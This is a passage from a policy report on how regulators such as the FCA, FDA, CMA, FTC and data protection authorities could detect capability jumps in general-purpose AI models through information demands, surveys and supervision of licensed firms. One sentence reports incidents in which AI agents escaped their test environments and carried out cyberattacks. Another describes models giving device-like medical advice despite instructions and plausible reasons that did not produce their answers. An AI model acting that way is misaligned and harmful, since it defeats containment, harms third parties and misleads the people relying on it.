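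On the same day, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) for licensed firms, which collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and its AI Lab. According to EconoTimes, these introduce no new requirements, and the FCA regards firms as responsible for AI services that third parties supply to them. In November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which describes its expectations of technology providers and social media platforms, as well as firms, that want to develop or deploy AI agents in financial services. These expectations cover developers only when they are targeting the financial sector, so they don't obviously apply to a developer that releases a better general-purpose chatbot.

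### Medical devices and intended use

In US law, software is a medical device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, treating or preventing disease, as Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains. The definition depends on intended use because one based on ability alone would cover far too much. A kitchen knife can cut skin, but only a knife sold for surgery must meet surgical standards. A medical textbook or a search engine can help someone identify an illness without being a device.

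There are two main exceptions for software that would otherwise be close to the line. The first is for clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide what to do. Congress excluded some of it from the definition of a device in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current interpretation. Software has to meet all four of these criteria to qualify:

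1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns from equipment that records signals, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).
2. It works with medical information, which includes patient data and trusted clinical references, as a summary by CITI Program, a training provider, puts it.
3. It supports the clinician's decision and does not drive it.
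4. The clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

A general-purpose chatbot would have trouble meeting these criteria. Many chatbots accept photographs, so a user can upload an X-ray and ask what it shows. A chatbot can also give plausible reasons that did not actually produce its answer, which makes the fourth criterion hard to satisfy. The exception is also for tools that professionals use, and CITI Program describes software for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory".

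Most general-purpose chatbots are outside the FDA's device rules, and need no exception from them, because their developers do not offer them for diagnosis.

The second exception covers low-risk products for general wellness, such as an app that encourages people to sleep more. The FDA's policy is not to regulate these, and its January 2026 guidance replaced a 2019 version, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. Here too, much depends on how a company describes its product. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to check that their claims, labels and marketing refer only to general wellness and not to specific diseases.

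JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that a product's functionality, as well as its wording, can bring it under FDA oversight, for example if the functionality suggests clinical decision-making or use in urgent situations. The FDA could therefore treat a chatbot as a device because of what it does, even if its developer had advertised it carefully. But the agency would first have to notice what the chatbot was doing.

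The 2026 revisions do not specifically address general-purpose models. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, observe that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as a way to promote innovation in AI. The agency issued them without asking for public comment. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the next day it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

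The FDA has little information about products that fall outside the definition of a medical device. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that their makers do not have to meet the requirements that apply to devices before and after they go on sale. As a result, the agency has a detailed file on an approved device but none on a general chatbot.

The UK test is similar. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices there, said in a 2023 blog post that a language model is unlikely to be a medical device if it is meant only for general purposes and its developer makes no medical claims. A model probably is a medical device if a company develops, adapts or directs it towards a medical purpose, or if its developer claims that people can use it for one.

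In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 a range of clinical scenarios, including emergencies, and instructed them to stay within the FDA's criteria for software that is not a medical device. Both models readily gave device-like decision support anyway. The experiment examined the kind of answer the models gave more than its accuracy, and both models are now old. Still, if models of that generation were already doing the work of a medical device, later gains in accuracy have made general-purpose models better at work that no medical regulator had cleared them to do.

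### One chatbot before and after an update

Suppose a developer adds a health section to its general-purpose chatbot and advertises it as help with sleep, diet and exercise. Users also ask it about their symptoms. On 100 written cases with known diagnoses, the chatbot's first suggestion is right 55 times. The developer then replaces the underlying model without changing the advertisements, and the chatbot's first suggestion is right 85 times.

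The table compares the chatbot with two other hypothetical products. One is a less accurate app that its maker sells for diagnosis. The other is a tool that a software company builds on the improved model to help hospitals decide which patients to see first.

| Product | Cases right out of 100 | Advertised purpose | Medical device duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot before the update | 55 | Sleep, diet and exercise | None |
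| Chatbot after the update | 85 | Sleep, diet and exercise | None, unless a regulator decides that its functions show a medical purpose |
| Diagnosis app | 55 | Diagnosing illness | Yes, for the app's maker |
| Hospital tool using the improved model | 85 | Deciding which patients are urgent | Yes, for the tool's maker |

The update changes none of the developer's duties under device law. The developer does not have to send the FDA or the MHRA its test results or tell them that the chatbot has improved. Its obligations under general consumer and data protection law are also unchanged, as is the professional responsibility of a doctor who consults the chatbot. The diagnosis app is much less accurate than the updated chatbot, but it has to meet device requirements because its maker said it was for diagnosis.

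The risk to the public may have changed a lot. In an invented example, 1,000 people with a serious illness describe their symptoms to the chatbot. Before the update, 450 get a wrong answer, but if only one in ten acts on the chatbot's answer without seeing a doctor, 45 people are misled. After the update, only 150 get a wrong answer, but if the chatbot's new reputation leads six in ten to rely on it alone, the number misled doubles to 90. The number who act on a correct answer also rises, from 55 to 510. A medical regulator would therefore want to know about improvements in accuracy as well as declines.

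If the developer advertised the updated chatbot as able to recognise heart attacks, the law would probably treat it as a medical device. This rule protects people from false medical claims, but it also gives the developer a reason to say little in public about how good its model is at diagnosis, even when the information is true and would be useful to a regulator.

### Are rules about outcomes enough?

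UK financial regulators have a principled reason for not tracking capabilities closely. According to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025), they told Parliament's Treasury Committee in late 2025 that their approach to AI is technology-neutral and focused on outcomes. The Consumer Duty requires a firm to act to deliver good outcomes for its retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable. If a bank's assistant recommends unsuitable loans, the bank is responsible whether the fault lies in an old statistical model or a new general-purpose one, so on this view the bank is the one that needs to understand the model.

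A rule based on outcomes covers abilities that nobody predicted, while a rule that named particular abilities would soon be out of date. When the FCA announced the Mills review, it called its outcome-based approach critical to keeping pace with change. Those who responded to the review asked for more clarity on how the current system applies to AI, not for a different system. Firms inside the perimeter also have a strong incentive to test their own tools, because they will have to answer for the results.

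The Treasury Committee concluded in its report of 20 January 2026 that regulators were not doing enough, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Freshfields (2026) reports that the committee warned of "potentially serious harm" to consumers and the financial system. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what the FCA expects of senior managers.

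One weakness of relying on outcomes is that a regulator can measure them only once they have happened, and a poor pension decision may take twenty years to show. Mills warns that when AI makes thousands of small decisions for a customer, the damage may come before the customer notices it. Yet his own proposed thresholds for intervening outside the perimeter depend mainly on observed harm, market distortion or firms exploiting gaps in the rules. The Consumer Duty looks ahead in one respect, by requiring firms to consider foreseeable harm. But a firm can foresee what a model might do to its customers only if it knows what the model can do, so the duty increases the need for information about capabilities.

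The more serious weakness is that these duties apply only to licensed firms. The 58-year-old who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a pension gets no protection from the Consumer Duty, even if a bank that is subject to the duty uses the same model. Consumer protection law may help in some cases, but Mills cites the Law Commission's finding that the law's effectiveness can depend on the context and that it may need reform. A criminal who uses the model to defraud customers is also outside the regulatory perimeter, and the duty would not deter him.

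Mills also sees limits to supervising firms one by one, since lenders that share a model each see only their own part of any pattern, as do hospitals that share one. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) summarises his conclusion that the UK's principles are a credible foundation but supervision cannot remain firm-by-firm. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026), the FCA's chief executive, similarly said that AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation and that the FCA was putting more emphasis on system-wide risk.

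The regulators' defence is therefore a convincing argument about what duties to impose on licensed firms, but a much weaker one against finding out what models can do. The FCA could keep all its technology-neutral rules and still test the main chatbots each month on the pension and debt questions that people actually ask. It would then see when the advice had become much better or worse, but it would not learn why, or what the developer already knew.

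## Powers to demand information from a model's developer

A developer usually knows more about its new model than anyone outside the company. Regulators with information powers can legally require people and companies to hand over documents, data or answers. Competition and data protection authorities can use these powers directly on a developer, but financial and medical regulators can usually use theirs only on the licensed firm or the maker of an approved product.

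### How a demand works

If a regulator hears a rumour that a developer's next model can imitate a bank customer's voice, it needs legal grounds to demand the developer's test results. Some regulators can demand information only if they suspect that someone has broken the law, while others can do so as part of a general study of an industry. The law also determines who has to answer, so a regulator whose power covers only "authorised firms" cannot use it on a developer that isn't one.

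Most powers to demand information cover only existing documents and answers to written questions, so a developer that never tested its model on voices can truthfully reply that it has no results. The regulator sets a deadline, usually within weeks, and companies often negotiate over how much they must search.

Penalties for failing to answer a formal demand vary widely. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission can fine a company up to 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and a European data protection authority can fine it up to 4 per cent. Under the US Federal Trade Commission Act, a company that ignores an order for a report forfeits several hundred dollars a day, up from $100 before inflation adjustments. A large developer could easily afford that, so a court order is the stronger threat.

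Confidentiality rules protect a developer that answers frankly, but they also make it harder for the regulator to warn others. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer and competition law, may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It can share them with law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. A bank supervisor that only wants to know what a new model can do might not qualify to receive them.

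### Competition authorities

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act (*Title 15* of the U.S. Code) lets the FTC order companies to file "annual or special" reports on their business, conduct, practices and management, even if it does not suspect anyone of breaking the law. Banks are exempt unless questioning them is necessary to investigate an industry outside banking, so in principle the FTC could ask banks what they have noticed about a developer's model.

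The CMA has two main ways to demand information. Under the *Enterprise Act 2002*, once it has published a market study notice or started a fuller market investigation, it can require any person to give evidence or produce documents. It can also require any business to supply "estimates, forecasts, returns or other information", which could include a developer's expectations for its next model. But it cannot demand anything that a civil court could not, and the power lasts only as long as the study or investigation and any follow-up.

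The second route, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, goes further. It lets the CMA regulate the largest technology firms and demand relevant information from any person to decide whether and how to do so. A notice can require the recipient to generate new information, to keep records it would not otherwise keep, or to perform "a specified demonstration or test". The CMA could therefore require a developer to run a new experiment. If a firm is under investigation or already designated for special regulation, the CMA can also commission a report from an outside expert and make the firm pay for it.

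The information must still be relevant to the CMA's work on digital markets. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. It initially left Google's Gemini assistant out of the search designation. The CMA could plausibly ask how a new model might change competition in search, but it would struggle to justify asking whether the model can diagnose rashes.

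Article 17 of the EU's Regulation 1/2003 allows the European Commission to open an inquiry into a whole sector when prices, trade patterns or other circumstances suggest that competition may not be working. The Commission can then ask companies for any information necessary to apply EU competition rules. It can fine a company for not answering only if it made the demand by formal decision and explained its purpose. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled such a demand to HeidelbergCement, in a cartel investigation, because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. A demand for everything a developer knows about its next model would run into the same problem.

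### The FTC's orders on companion chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC used section 6(b) on AI developers to study chatbots that act as companions. According to its announcement, it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The study's subject was narrow, but the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* defined a companion product as almost any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication. Its examples include programs that offer emotional support, professional advice or entertainment, so a general-purpose chatbot could easily qualify.

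Each company had 45 days to answer the FTC's 23 requests, and one of its officials had to swear to the reply. Within 14 days, the company had to say which requests it could not fully answer and who held the missing information. It could also ask the FTC's staff to narrow the search.

Several of the requests are close to what a regulator would need to detect a capability jump:

- The company had to list products it was developing or planning to deploy, as well as those already on sale.
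- It had to identify the model behind each product, with dates, and say whether another company had developed it.
- If it had developed the model itself, it had to describe how it had trained, tested and red-teamed it (red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses).
- It had to produce its assessments of harm from before the first launch and before any update with "materially different or improved features, capabilities, accuracy, or reliability".
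- For each assessment it had to give the version, the release date, the main measures and thresholds, and the job title of whoever approved the release.

These requests show that the FTC believes it can demand information about unpublished test results and unfinished products. They would also expose some silent updates, because the company had to report material changes even if it had not announced them.

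The order was much weaker as a source of early warning. It covered the period from January 2022 until the company had fully complied, and did not require the company to tell the FTC about later upgrades or new models.

The study also began after people had raised concerns. Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that companies' own employees might have warned them that they were not doing enough to protect young users. She had encouraged the FTC to study the matter in response. The order therefore asked for documents about concerns that employees had raised, which could be especially revealing.

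More than a year later, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings. It may have learned a lot in private, and staff need time to work through answers from seven companies. For an earlier study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, the FTC sent orders in January 2024 and published a staff report about a year later (FTC, 2025). That pace is reasonable for a study of business deals, but a developer may replace its model several times in a year. Other regulators, hospitals and banks would see only the published report.

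### From a study to an investigation

In 2026 the FTC used a different power, the civil investigative demand, which is a type of subpoena for gathering evidence before possible litigation. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened an investigation that summer and confirmed it on 30 September. Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks. On 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand that, according to Axios, was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

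The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand only where there may have been a violation of the law, here consumer protection law, but the demand lets it compel people to testify, which makes it easier to follow up on written answers. Axios's source said the FTC planned to do this with senior executives. The FTC also intended to send demands to outside AI organisations. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names one outside organisation under investigation, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. An outside tester may know about a model's abilities before the public does, and can sometimes show whether the developer's account is complete.

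The FTC did not wait for products to go on sale, since some of the incidents involved unreleased models, but it was following up on incidents that the developers had already disclosed. The investigation could reveal what else the companies knew at the time. That would help the FTC judge their conduct, but months after the events.

### Data protection authorities

Under Article 58(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), national authorities can order a controller (which decides why and how to use personal data) or a processor (which handles the data for a controller) to provide any information they need for their tasks. The authorities can also carry out audits and obtain access to premises and equipment.

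Data protection law covers most developers of general-purpose models. They train their models on web text, which contains names and biographies, and their chatbots receive whatever users type about themselves and others. Even a developer that gives its model away and never sees users' questions has probably used personal data in training. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. An authority may therefore need to find out what the finished model can reveal about people.

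A data protection authority can demand information from a developer without suspecting an infringement. Article 57 of the GDPR tasks it with monitoring technological developments that affect the protection of personal data, which is unusually close to a legal duty to look for new capabilities. Training a model gives the authority grounds to ask questions, even if the developer has not released the model.

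However, the questions have to concern personal data. An authority could use this power to ask whether a model can name the patients in anonymised hospital records or infer someone's illness from their shopping, but not whether it gives better pension advice. A question about finding software flaws would be borderline. Such flaws threaten personal data almost everywhere, but most have little to do with how the developer itself handles data.

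Similarly, under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, the Information Commissioner can send a controller or processor an information notice for anything reasonably required for the Commissioner's work. Other people have to answer only in narrower circumstances, mainly when the Commissioner is investigating a suspected breach. In an urgent case the deadline can be as short as 24 hours, which makes this the fastest of the powers compared here if the Commissioner already knows that something urgent has happened.

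### Financial and medical regulators

Section 165 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, demand information from authorised firms and certain people connected with them, such as companies in the same group. If asked, a bank would have to hand over its own tests of a developer's model and any results the developer had shared with it. An independent developer would not have to answer under this section merely because a bank was its customer.

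Section 165A reaches further, but only the PRA can use it. It covers companies that provide services to authorised firms, if the PRA considers that the service, or a failure to provide it, would be likely to pose a serious threat to the stability of the UK financial system. If most large banks relied on one model to approve payments, its developer might meet that test. The section would not cover the developer of a model that attackers used against banks if that developer supplied no services to authorised firms. The separate regime for critical third parties has its own information powers, but these also apply only to companies that supply financial firms.

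If the FCA suspected that a chatbot's developer was giving regulated financial advice without permission, as Fatchett argues, it could also appoint investigators with the power to question anyone who might have relevant information.

The FDA can inspect the premises of medical device makers, examine records that the law requires them to keep, and order further study of some devices after they go on sale. These powers do not extend to a model developer merely because doctors use its chatbot. If a company builds a diagnostic device on another company's model, the FDA deals mainly with the device's maker.

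The FDA has indirect leverage over a model's developer. It can refuse to let a medical device on to the market until the device's maker provides better evidence about the underlying model. The developer can then send confidential technical information to the FDA, in what the agency calls a master file, without showing it to the device's maker. Submitting a master file is voluntary, and a developer with little interest in medical customers may choose not to.

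### The powers compared

The table sets out what each power could compel an independent developer to disclose, with the UK and US examples for finance and medicine.

| Power | Trigger and reach | Unpublished test results | Results on an unreleased model | Continuing notice of upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition:** FTC special report | General study; most companies except banks | Yes | Yes | Possible, because the law allows annual reports |
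| CMA market study | Published notice; any person | Yes, if relevant to the study | Yes, if relevant | Only while the study or investigation continues |
| CMA digital markets notice | Relevance to digital markets work; any person, with limits abroad | Yes, and the CMA can order new tests | Yes, if relevant | Perhaps, but only for that work |
| EU sector inquiry | Signs of weak competition; companies | Yes, if necessary | Yes, if necessary | No express power |
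| **Data protection:** GDPR order | Authority's tasks; controllers and processors | Yes, on personal data | Yes, if personal data is involved | No express power, but orders can be repeated |
| UK information notice | Commissioner's functions; mainly controllers and processors | Yes, on personal data | Yes, if personal data is involved | No express power, but notices can be repeated |
| **Finance:** UK section 165 | Regulator's functions; authorised firms and connected people | Only from the firm, if it has them | Only from the firm, if it has them | Only through the firm |
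| UK section 165A | Serious threat to stability; service providers | Yes, if relevant to stability | Unlikely before banks use it | No express power |
| **Medicine:** FDA inspections and records | Medical devices; mainly their makers | Rarely | Rarely | Only for changes to the device |

The regulators most likely to face problems from a jump in models' financial or medical capabilities have the weakest direct powers over developers. The FTC has the broadest formal powers, but no particular expertise in bank fraud or medical diagnosis.

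### Knowing what to ask

A regulator may not use even a strong power if it doesn't know there is anything to ask about. In February 2026 the FTC could probably have ordered Anthropic to report on the cyber abilities of its unreleased models, but it had no obvious reason to do so until the press reported the leaked draft about Claude Mythos on 26 March. If it had served an order that day, with the 45-day deadline it gave the chatbot companies, the answer would have been due on 10 May, about a month after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

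A new capability can also fall outside the wording of an order. The companion order asked for assessments of "negative impacts", meaning actual or potential adverse effects. A developer that found in an experiment that its chatbot had become excellent at pension advice could reasonably regard this as good news and leave it out. The developer might have mentioned the experiment when answering the order's broader question about how it tested its model, but an official reading thousands of pages about children's safety could easily miss it.

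Open questions could alert a regulator to abilities it had not thought of. For example, it could ask the developer for the five abilities that improved most since the previous version, and for any result that surprised the company's own staff. The answers would be less precise than the answer to a narrow question, such as whether the model can imitate voices, but the regulator could then follow up with a specific demand.

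### Standing requests

A standing request would require a developer to report on every new version, and on any change in tools or computing budget that made a large difference, without a new demand each time. Each brief report would cover what had changed, which abilities had improved and how the developer had tested them. A regulator could also ask for notice before release when a test result crossed an agreed threshold.

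Existing laws offer precedents for regular reporting. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act expressly allows annual reports, and the same part of the U.S. Code refers to quarterly financial reports. In the UK, section 311 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the CMA require information from companies that distribute or sell motor fuel. The CMA has used this power to monitor prices and margins regularly without opening a new market study each time. Parliament could write a similar power for developers of general-purpose models.

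Timing would determine how useful the reports were. If a developer reported each quarter and had 45 days to do so, a jump in capability on a random day would be reported about 90 days later on average, and up to 136 days later. If the developer had to report within five days of a release, the regulator would learn within that time about anything the developer knew when it reported. Reporting before release could let the regulator learn of a new ability before the model came out. None of these arrangements would reveal an ability that the developer had not discovered.

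Developers would object to the amount of work. The companion order required monthly user numbers, complaints and revenue, among much else, and it would be unreasonable to require a similar response for every release. A two-page report would take far less work, since a developer that has tested its model already has most of the material. Several regulators could share one form and each add a few questions. In the United States, asking ten or more companies the same questions generally requires White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, so the FTC would probably start with nine developers or fewer.

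The risk to trade secrets is a more serious objection. A rival who obtained reports on unreleased models would learn a great deal about a developer's plans, and a criminal might learn which abilities to look for. The ban on publishing trade secrets doesn't prevent leaks or hacking. The FTC's former programme for collecting figures on companies' lines of business offers a partial solution. Congress allowed only designated sworn officials to see an individual company's reports, and only for statistical purposes. Similar limits might make developers more candid, but regulators would need an exception for urgent warnings. Otherwise, officials who learned of a new way to commit fraud could not tell the banks.

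Compulsory reporting could also discourage testing. A developer that has to report every alarming result may run fewer experiments or avoid recording the results. A power to order specific tests, like the CMA's, would partly counter this, as would requiring a named executive to confirm which abilities the company had *not* tested.

The strictest limit on these powers is territorial. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA can send a notice abroad only to certain people, including anyone who carries on business in the UK. McQuail, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, note that overseas companies had challenged the CMA's older powers in court. The new law makes the legal position clearer, but the CMA would still have trouble enforcing a notice against a developer with no staff or assets in the UK.

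In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected this and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, but still did not get the answers it wanted. If anyone can download and run a model, even a complete ban on the developer's service would leave the capability available. A standing request would therefore work best with large developers that want to do business in the regulator's country, and the regulator would need another way to learn about the rest.

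## Supervision through licensed firms and their suppliers

Bank supervisors can question every bank that uses a model, even if they cannot question the model's developer. The banks can in turn question their software suppliers, some of which deal directly with the developer. Financial and medical regulators get much of their information about general-purpose models through such chains of customers, though each company in a chain passes on only part of what it knows.

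### How news of a change travels

Suppose a bank records its customers' phone calls and summarises them with a vendor's software, which runs on a general-purpose model. The model's developer then releases a new version that can detect signs of early dementia in the way people speak. The bank could use this ability to protect vulnerable customers, but a dishonest salesperson could also use it to find them.

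The developer knows how it trained the new version and has hundreds of test results, perhaps including one that revealed the new ability. Its release note mentions better understanding of audio but leaves out most of the results, because few customers want them and competitors would see them too.

The vendor tests only whether the new version produces accurate summaries quickly and at an acceptable price. The product doesn't use the model to assess a speaker's health, so the vendor has no reason to find out whether the model could do so. It sends its client banks a notice promising better summaries.

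At the bank, the notice goes to a team that handles changes from hundreds of suppliers. The team wants to know whether the product will still work and whether customers' data will stay where it is. It may not learn which model the product uses, or even that the product contains one. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms named embedded or "hidden" models among the three risks they expected to grow most over the next three years.

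When the supervisor next asks about material changes in the bank's use of AI, the bank truthfully reports a routine upgrade to its call software, and its suppliers haven't concealed anything either.

The supply chain is often shorter in medicine, because a device maker may build directly on a developer's model. But the maker also tests only for its device's intended use and reports to the regulator only changes that matter for that use.

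Some invented figures show how delays and omissions add up. If the vendor sends notices monthly, the bank's risk committee meets quarterly and the supervisor discusses AI with the bank quarterly, the average wait is about 15 days for the notice and 45 days for each meeting, or 105 days in total. If the developer, the vendor and the bank each pass on the important detail seven times in ten, it reaches the supervisor about one time in three. Asking more banks helps if they use different vendors, but if they all use the same vendor and it left the detail out, the other banks won't have it either.

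Contracts could require suppliers to give better notice of new capabilities. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets rules on technology risk for financial firms, requires contracts for important services to oblige the supplier to report developments that might materially affect its ability to provide the service at the agreed level. Under such a clause, a supplier would have to report the loss of a data centre but not a large improvement in its model's ability to interpret voices, because the improvement would not make the service worse.

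A more useful notice would name the model and its version, give the date of the change, list any new tools or types of input, and mention large improvements in abilities that the product does not use. The vendor can pass on only what the developer tells it, and a small vendor has little power to demand more. A large bank that buys directly from the developer is in a much better position to demand these details.

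Supervisors can learn of public changes to a model from the developer's release notes on the day they appear, without relying on banks and their suppliers to report them. But they usually lack a list of the banks that use the model, and surveys are one way to compile it.

### Surveys of financial firms

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed financial firms about AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. They published the latest results on 26 October in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Participation was voluntary, and firms had until 31 July to respond, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms answered, up from 118 in 2024, and that 105 completed the full version of the survey, which had detailed questions on AI agents.

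Of the firms that responded in 2026, 86 per cent were using AI, compared with 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022. Foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) made up 17 per cent of the uses firms reported in 2024, and generative AI made up 56 per cent of the systems reported in 2026. The categories overlap heavily but are not the same, and the regulators caution that the surveys also differed in scope and in who responded. Still, the increase is so large that general-purpose models have very probably become a much bigger part of the AI that banks and insurers use.

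Firms also increasingly depend on outside suppliers. Third-party systems made up 17 per cent of the total in 2022, 33 per cent in 2024 and 39 per cent in 2026. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the third-party share of the systems firms consider most important to their business rose from 35 per cent in 2024 to 53 per cent in 2026.

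In 2024, 46 per cent of firms said they only partially understood the AI they used, mainly because of third-party models. In the 2026 survey, according to Wraight, 77 per cent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had developed themselves, but only 24 per cent said the same of third-party systems, for which 81 per cent relied on vendor assurances and their contracts. A supervisor who asks a bank about a vendor's model will therefore often receive the vendor's own description of it.

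Only about half of the firms that completed the full survey reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI systems, although 94 per cent had policies or principles for AI. These figures are self-reported, and firms with weak controls may have been less willing to take part in a voluntary survey, so the true figures across the industry could well be worse.

The surveys are much too infrequent to provide early warning. Nearly two years passed between the 2024 and 2026 reports. At the pace Mills observed, developers would release roughly 60 frontier models in two years. If the regulators keep to the same timetable, a model released in August 2026 will first appear in firms' answers in the summer of 2028. Even then, the answers will mostly cover how firms use the model, not what else it can do.

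The Bank of England uses surveys, and its supervisors now also discuss AI adoption regularly with firms, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

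A much shorter survey could make those conversations more useful. The ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43 per cent of all systems reported in 2026. By asking just those ten firms each month which models and versions they use, supervisors could keep an up-to-date list covering a large part of the industry's AI. They would then know which firms to call as soon as a developer announced a new version.

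Other countries face similar difficulties. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption in finance and lacked good data and common definitions. If one country counts "generative AI systems" and another counts "foundation model use cases", nobody can add their totals together. The FSB proposed indicators of how widely firms use AI and how heavily they depend on a few suppliers, and encouraged authorities to share information and align their definitions. Once somebody had discovered a new ability, such indicators would show which countries' banks were exposed to it.

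### Examining how a bank controls its models

Examiners can ask follow-up questions and inspect a bank's records, so they can learn more than they would from a survey. When they examine models, they usually start with model risk management, which is how a bank tries to avoid losses from models that are wrong or that its staff misuse. US bank regulators set out the standard approach in 2011. Under it, the bank keeps an inventory of its models, people who did not build a model check it before and after it goes into use, and senior managers set limits on how staff may use it.

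A vendor's general-purpose model is harder to check in this way than a credit-scoring model, partly because there may be no single correct summary or piece of advice to compare its output with. The most common governance difficulty in the 2026 UK survey, named by 54 per cent of respondents, was applying model risk management to vendors' models.

April's revised guidance (OCC Bulletin 2026-13) does not cover generative and agentic systems. In November 2026 the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners, mainly about these systems. The framework calls them "Super Intelligence", the term US federal agencies have used for artificial intelligence since an executive order in October. The term does not mean AI beyond human ability.

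The framework has sixteen components, including suppliers, monitoring and testing. The OCC puts suppliers and testing under assurance, which means evidence that a bank's controls still work. It puts monitoring under oversight, which covers who watches the system and who is accountable for it. For the call-summary product, an examiner could ask what the vendor has agreed to disclose about changes, which employee reviews the summaries, and when the bank last checked that the product could not open records without permission.

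These are good questions about the bank's controls, but a bank could answer them all well without knowing that the model can now detect dementia. The OCC also advises that banks may classify a system's risk by its possible consequences, how much authority they give it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. Its example is a simple program that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

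That is a sensible way to decide where controls matter most. But if the drafting model became far more capable while its job stayed the same, the bank could reasonably leave it in the lowest risk category. The OCC does say that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. An examiner could therefore ask banks to reconsider a system's category whenever the underlying model changes.

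The framework is a guide for examiners and its suggestions are illustrative, so it gives banks no new duty to report model changes. The OCC plans to update it regularly and asks examiners to adapt it to each bank's size and risks.

State attorneys general want Congress to go further than the federal banking agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the attorneys general had warned Congress of the danger. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, was more optimistic about existing methods, however. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already had the tools to ensure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though the federal guidance stopped short of rules.

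Harker's argument is fairly strong for a bank's own systems. Under existing law, examiners can ask a bank which models it uses and request its test results. These powers are less useful when the bank has no results to hand over, or when the danger comes from someone else's use of a model.

Examiners can also change their questions faster than legislators can change the law. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models. The questions included whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The last is the closest to a question about capability, because a bank can answer it properly only if it has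 tried to find out what its systems might do without permission.

How quickly supervisors get answers to such questions depends on the bank. The largest US banks have supervisory teams that follow them all year, while smaller banks generally have a full examination every 12 or 18 months. Regulators can also postpone examinations, as the Federal Reserve and the OCC did with some cyber examinations after Mythos.

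An examiner who finds a problem may not be able to press the bank to fix it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Senator Warren, who also objects to the proposed rule on likely harm, has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism.

### Medical updates approved in advance

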